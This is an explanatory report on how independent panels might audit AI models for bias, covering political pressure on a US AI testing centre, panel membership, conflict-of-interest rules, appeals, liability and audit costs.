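Public funding makes a panel less dependent on companies, but it can give politicians influence over the results. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, part of the US Commerce Department, tests the safety of new AI models. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), two unnamed former officials say the center's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House.

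The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. One lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next resigned after a few months. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. The White House has been reluctant to share other information too. It declined to say whether it would publish its framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

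Critics worry that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring it more attention and money. Neither news report shows that anybody changed a finding, and much of the evidence comes from unnamed officials. The lack of published reports is a more concrete problem, because outsiders can't check unpublished results for political interference.

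A bias panel in the same position might face more pressure than a safety centre. The administration has already specified in its purchasing rules which ideological judgments developers should keep out of models, so a panel's finding could contradict the administration's political position. A law could require the panel to publish every result by a fixed date, so that a missing report would at least be obvious.

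### Who should sit on a bias panel

In a survey that Kalkar and colleagues cite, respondents rated technical expertise as the most important condition for credible verification. But no single kind of expert can judge every part of a bias audit. For the bank, a seven-member panel might have two statisticians, a model specialist, a lawyer, a credit expert and two people from groups that the bank turns down more often.

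- The statisticians would decide how many applications to test and whether chance could explain a gap.
- The model specialist would judge whether a steering result meant anything and whether the panel was testing the right version of the model.
- The lawyer would know which attributes the law protects and which terms of access the panel should refuse.
- The credit expert would recognise when an invented application looked nothing like a real one.
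- The people from affected groups would suggest cues and harms that the others might overlook, such as the way people in their neighbourhood write to a bank.

The last group should have votes and pay, not just a chance to comment on the final report. Many hidden biases appear only with the right cue, so these members can affect what the panel finds. Kalkar and colleagues point to a proposal for testing whether AI is accessible, which would include people with disabilities on the test teams and try the tools in homes and workplaces. Two people can't represent everyone the bank refuses, so the panel should also take evidence from outside.

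Paid staff would do most of the testing, since seven part-time members couldn't run thousands of applications through a model themselves. The members would choose the questions, check the methods and sign the conclusions.

Conflict-of-interest rules need precise limits. Vishwarupe and colleagues would exclude academics who had received money from a leading AI developer in the past 24 months. Members would also have to step aside if they had published with a submitting author in the past five years, had a close relative at the organisation, or held a significant stake in it. Employees of AI companies could advise but not vote. Brundage and colleagues add waiting periods for people who move between industry and auditing, in either direction.

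Requiring members to disclose their interests is a weaker safeguard than barring those with conflicts. The UN's scientific panel on AI has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity and must disclose financial, professional and personal interests. Critics can object to what a member discloses, but somebody still has to decide which interests disqualify a member. It's better to decide this before naming anyone, because a rule written during a dispute will look like a judgment on one person.

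Strict conflict-of-interest rules also reduce the already small number of people who can serve on a panel. Suppose a country has 60 people who can audit a large language model, and 40 of them have taken money from a developer in the past two years. If half of the other 20 have published with staff of the developer being audited, only 10 remain eligible. A panel could recruit specialists from related fields, such as medical statistics, and train them.

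Credentials don't guarantee good work, so Kalkar and colleagues suggest testing auditors as forensic laboratories test their staff. Where possible, test cases would be mixed into ordinary work so that the auditors couldn't recognise them. An outside body could give a bias panel a model with a known gap of 4 points. A team that repeatedly reported no gap would have to improve its methods before auditing another bank.

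### Political balance

Financial conflicts of interest are easier to manage, because members can sell their shares or step aside. Kalkar and colleagues leave political and ideological conflicts as an open problem. They argue that auditors can have values and still be neutral, as long as those values don't determine the finding in advance.

The case for balance is strongest when the panel tests for political slant. Members with similar views may all consider a slanted answer neutral, or never think of a question that would embarrass their own side. A mixed panel is more likely to notice the slant and ask the question. Its findings may also survive a change of government, since the new leaders would find it harder to dismiss them as the work of their opponents. Balance matters even in a loan audit, because members have to choose between fairness measures, and that choice depends partly on values.

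The objection is that members who represent parties will bargain over the results. Suppose the bank's chatbot refuses 12% of requests to criticise politicians from one party and 6% of matching requests about the other. One side wants to call this serious bias and the other noise, so they agree on "slight differences". Their agreement adds no evidence for that wording. Members might also trade findings, for example by agreeing to leave a racial gap in lending out of the report if the chatbot result is left out too.

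A panel can reduce this risk if its members agree, before testing starts, on the prompts, the sample size and the gap that would count as a failure. The staff would then run the tests, and the panel would have to publish the results whatever they were. Members could still disagree about what the 6-point gap meant.

Members might then bargain over which questions to include, and each side might veto the ones it feared. To prevent this, each group of members could add, say, 50 questions to a test of 200 without the others' consent. The staff would check only that the wording was clear and that each question had a fair counterpart, and would report the results for each group's questions separately.

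Party balance is also a poor substitute for the other kinds of expertise. A panel with equal numbers from two parties could still have no statistician and no one who has ever been turned down by a bank. People disagree about what neutrality means, which is a good reason to include members with different politics, but not to let parties appoint most of the panel.

### How a panel answers for its own work

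A panel can make mistakes or treat a company unfairly, so outsiders need a way to check it. Kalkar and colleagues set out much of the necessary procedure. Adapted to the bank, it could work like this:

1. Before testing, the panel records its question, the version of the model, the methods and the evidence it needs. The final report separates these planned tests from anything the panel tried later.
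2. The report lists the access that the panel asked for and what it received. If the bank withheld something important, the panel can report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion.
3. The bank gets time to correct factual errors, but can't change the conclusions. It then replies to each recommendation and explains what it will do or why it disagrees.
4. The panel retests whatever the bank has changed, and checks that the repair hasn't caused a new problem elsewhere.
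5. Disagreements that remain stay visible in the record.

The right to report "insufficient evidence" stops a company from gaining by withholding data. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside developer for data from its automated system. The agency failed to give the state's auditor credible and complete data on time, which delayed later audits. A bank could have the same trouble getting data from its model's developer, even if it wanted to cooperate.

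Members who disagree with the majority should be able to publish a dissent. A useful dissent would identify the choice behind the disagreement, for example by showing that the gap falls from 5 points to 2 after accounting for credit history. Vishwarupe and colleagues would have members sign their public statement by role instead of by name. This protects individuals from pressure, and a panel could still number its dissents or state how the vote split.

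Appeals should go to different people depending on the dispute. Under the plan by Kalkar and colleagues, an arbitrator would make binding decisions about access, while a second team that had no part in the original audit would review disputed technical findings. A protected reserve would fund the second team, so neither the companies nor the first auditors could block it. The idea comes from UK financial regulation, where the regulator can order an outside expert to review a firm at the firm's expense.

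When a second team repeats the test, its result will differ a little by chance. If the margins of error are m₁ and m₂, and the samples are independent, the margin for the difference is

margin = √(m₁² + m₂²)

Suppose the first team measures a gap of 6 points and the second a gap of 4, each with a margin of error of 2 points. The margin of error for the difference is about 2.8 points, so a 2-point disagreement is no reason to doubt either team. If the second team had measured a gap of 1 point, the two would need to compare their applications and methods.

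The panel's overseers should also inspect its routine work. Kalkar and colleagues propose that they review a mix of randomly chosen audits, high-stakes audits and audits that drew credible complaints. An auditor whose conclusion was unsupported would have to redo the analysis at its own expense, and could lose its licence after repeated failures.

A panel should withdraw a finding when an important part of the audited system changes. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. A certificate that says only "this bank's AI is fair" would remain in use after the evidence for it was out of date.

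### Liability and legal protection

If an auditor wrongly clears a model, the bank using it may stop looking for bias. Customers may also find it harder to prove discrimination in court, especially under a law like Connecticut's, which lets the company use the report in its defence. If auditors are not liable for careless reports, the threat of losing future work may be the only thing that keeps them careful.

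The draft Great American AI Act would protect licensed auditors of catastrophic risks from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. That would protect even an auditor who forgot to test half of the applications. But under unlimited liability, auditors might refuse difficult cases or write reports too cautious to use. A reasonable compromise for bias audits would protect auditors who followed their published method and disclosed its limits, but let people sue those who ignored the method or hid a known problem.

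Outside researchers need a different kind of protection. Some companies have used anti-hacking laws or civil lawsuits to stop outsiders from collecting data about their systems, according to Stanford HAI. A researcher who sends invented applications to a bank may also break its terms of service. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours, which legally protect good-faith testing if the tester follows established practices. For a bias test, those practices could include keeping customers' data private and declining any loan offered to an invented applicant.

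### One panel or many outside auditors

A single well-equipped panel can investigate causes of bias that outsiders can't reach, and a company can protect its secrets more easily when only one team has access. But the panel can become a bottleneck, and if a government or company gains control of it, nobody else may be able to check its work.

Many auditors with shallow access are harder to control and will try more kinds of input. Suppose a bias appears only with a particular dialect or type of name, and each outside auditor has a 10% chance of trying it. With ten independent auditors, the chance that at least one finds the bias is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If they all copy the same published list of names, ten auditors are no more likely to find it than one.

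More auditors also produce more false alarms, just as testing more models does. Companies could then dismiss real findings along with the false ones. Somebody has to retest the suspicious results with new applications to see which are real.

The two arrangements therefore work better together. Outsiders found the skewed delivery on Facebook by buying ads, but a reviewer got the access needed to verify Meta's changes only through a court settlement. Journalists, researchers and a bank's customers could similarly look for gaps, and the panel could use its deeper access to confirm and explain them. Raji's database of reported harms would help the panel choose the most urgent cases.

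Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest a middle course, in which several secure organisations share the confidential reviews. This would add capacity, let each organisation specialise and avoid dependence on one country's politics. It could also lead to uneven standards, so a central panel would compare a sample of the organisations' decisions. The conference would assign the reviews to stop authors from choosing the most lenient organisation. In bias audits, a university might review language models used in hiring, while a financial regulator's laboratory reviewed models used in lending.

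### Money and capacity

Published figures give a rough idea of the cost, although the organisations do very different jobs:

| Work | Reported resources |
|---|---|
| Pymetrics audit | About $104,000 |
| Confidential review of one research paper | 40 to 60 hours, shared among the panel |
| METR's inquiry at OpenAI | Three people on site for six days, plus $400,000 of computing credits |
| US testing centre | $10 million a year |
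| UK counterpart | About $80 million a year |
| Meta's Oversight Board | $130 million for its first six years |

Vishwarupe and colleagues calculate a panel's capacity by multiplying the number of members by the hours each can give. Six people with 50 hours each have 300 hours, enough to review five to seven papers. The proposed first trial would be limited to five. These reviewers would check evidence that the papers' authors had already prepared, so a panel that had to collect its own evidence would manage far fewer cases.

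An investigation inside a developer takes much more time. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI comes to 24 person-months. If each person-month costs $25,000 in pay and overheads, such an audit would cost $600,000, excluding computing costs. The US centre's entire budget would cover about 16 of these audits a year. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between releases at leading developers, so three such developers would release about 18 models a year.

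A panel of this size could not inspect every model deeply, so it would have to concentrate on systems that affect many people, make decisions that are hard to reverse, or have already drawn complaints. A model used for loan decisions might qualify, but the same model used for drafting emails would not.

Kalkar and colleagues want companies to pay through a compulsory pooled fund, with larger fees for more complex work. US law already makes companies pay towards the oversight of financial auditors, and drug makers' fees help fund government reviews of new medicines. Pooling stops any one company from punishing an auditor by withholding its fee, but the whole industry could still lobby for a smaller fund, so a public body should approve a budget that runs for several years.

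Cost matters even more for small deployers. Desai warns that expensive audits could shut smaller firms out, and a local bank can't spend $600,000 on a deep audit of one loan model. Ten banks using the same product could share a deep audit of the developer's model and each pay for a local test. If a local test costs $50,000, each bank would pay $110,000 instead of $650,000. Each would still need its own test because banks have different applicants, instructions and approval thresholds, and a model that passes at one bank may treat people unfairly at another.
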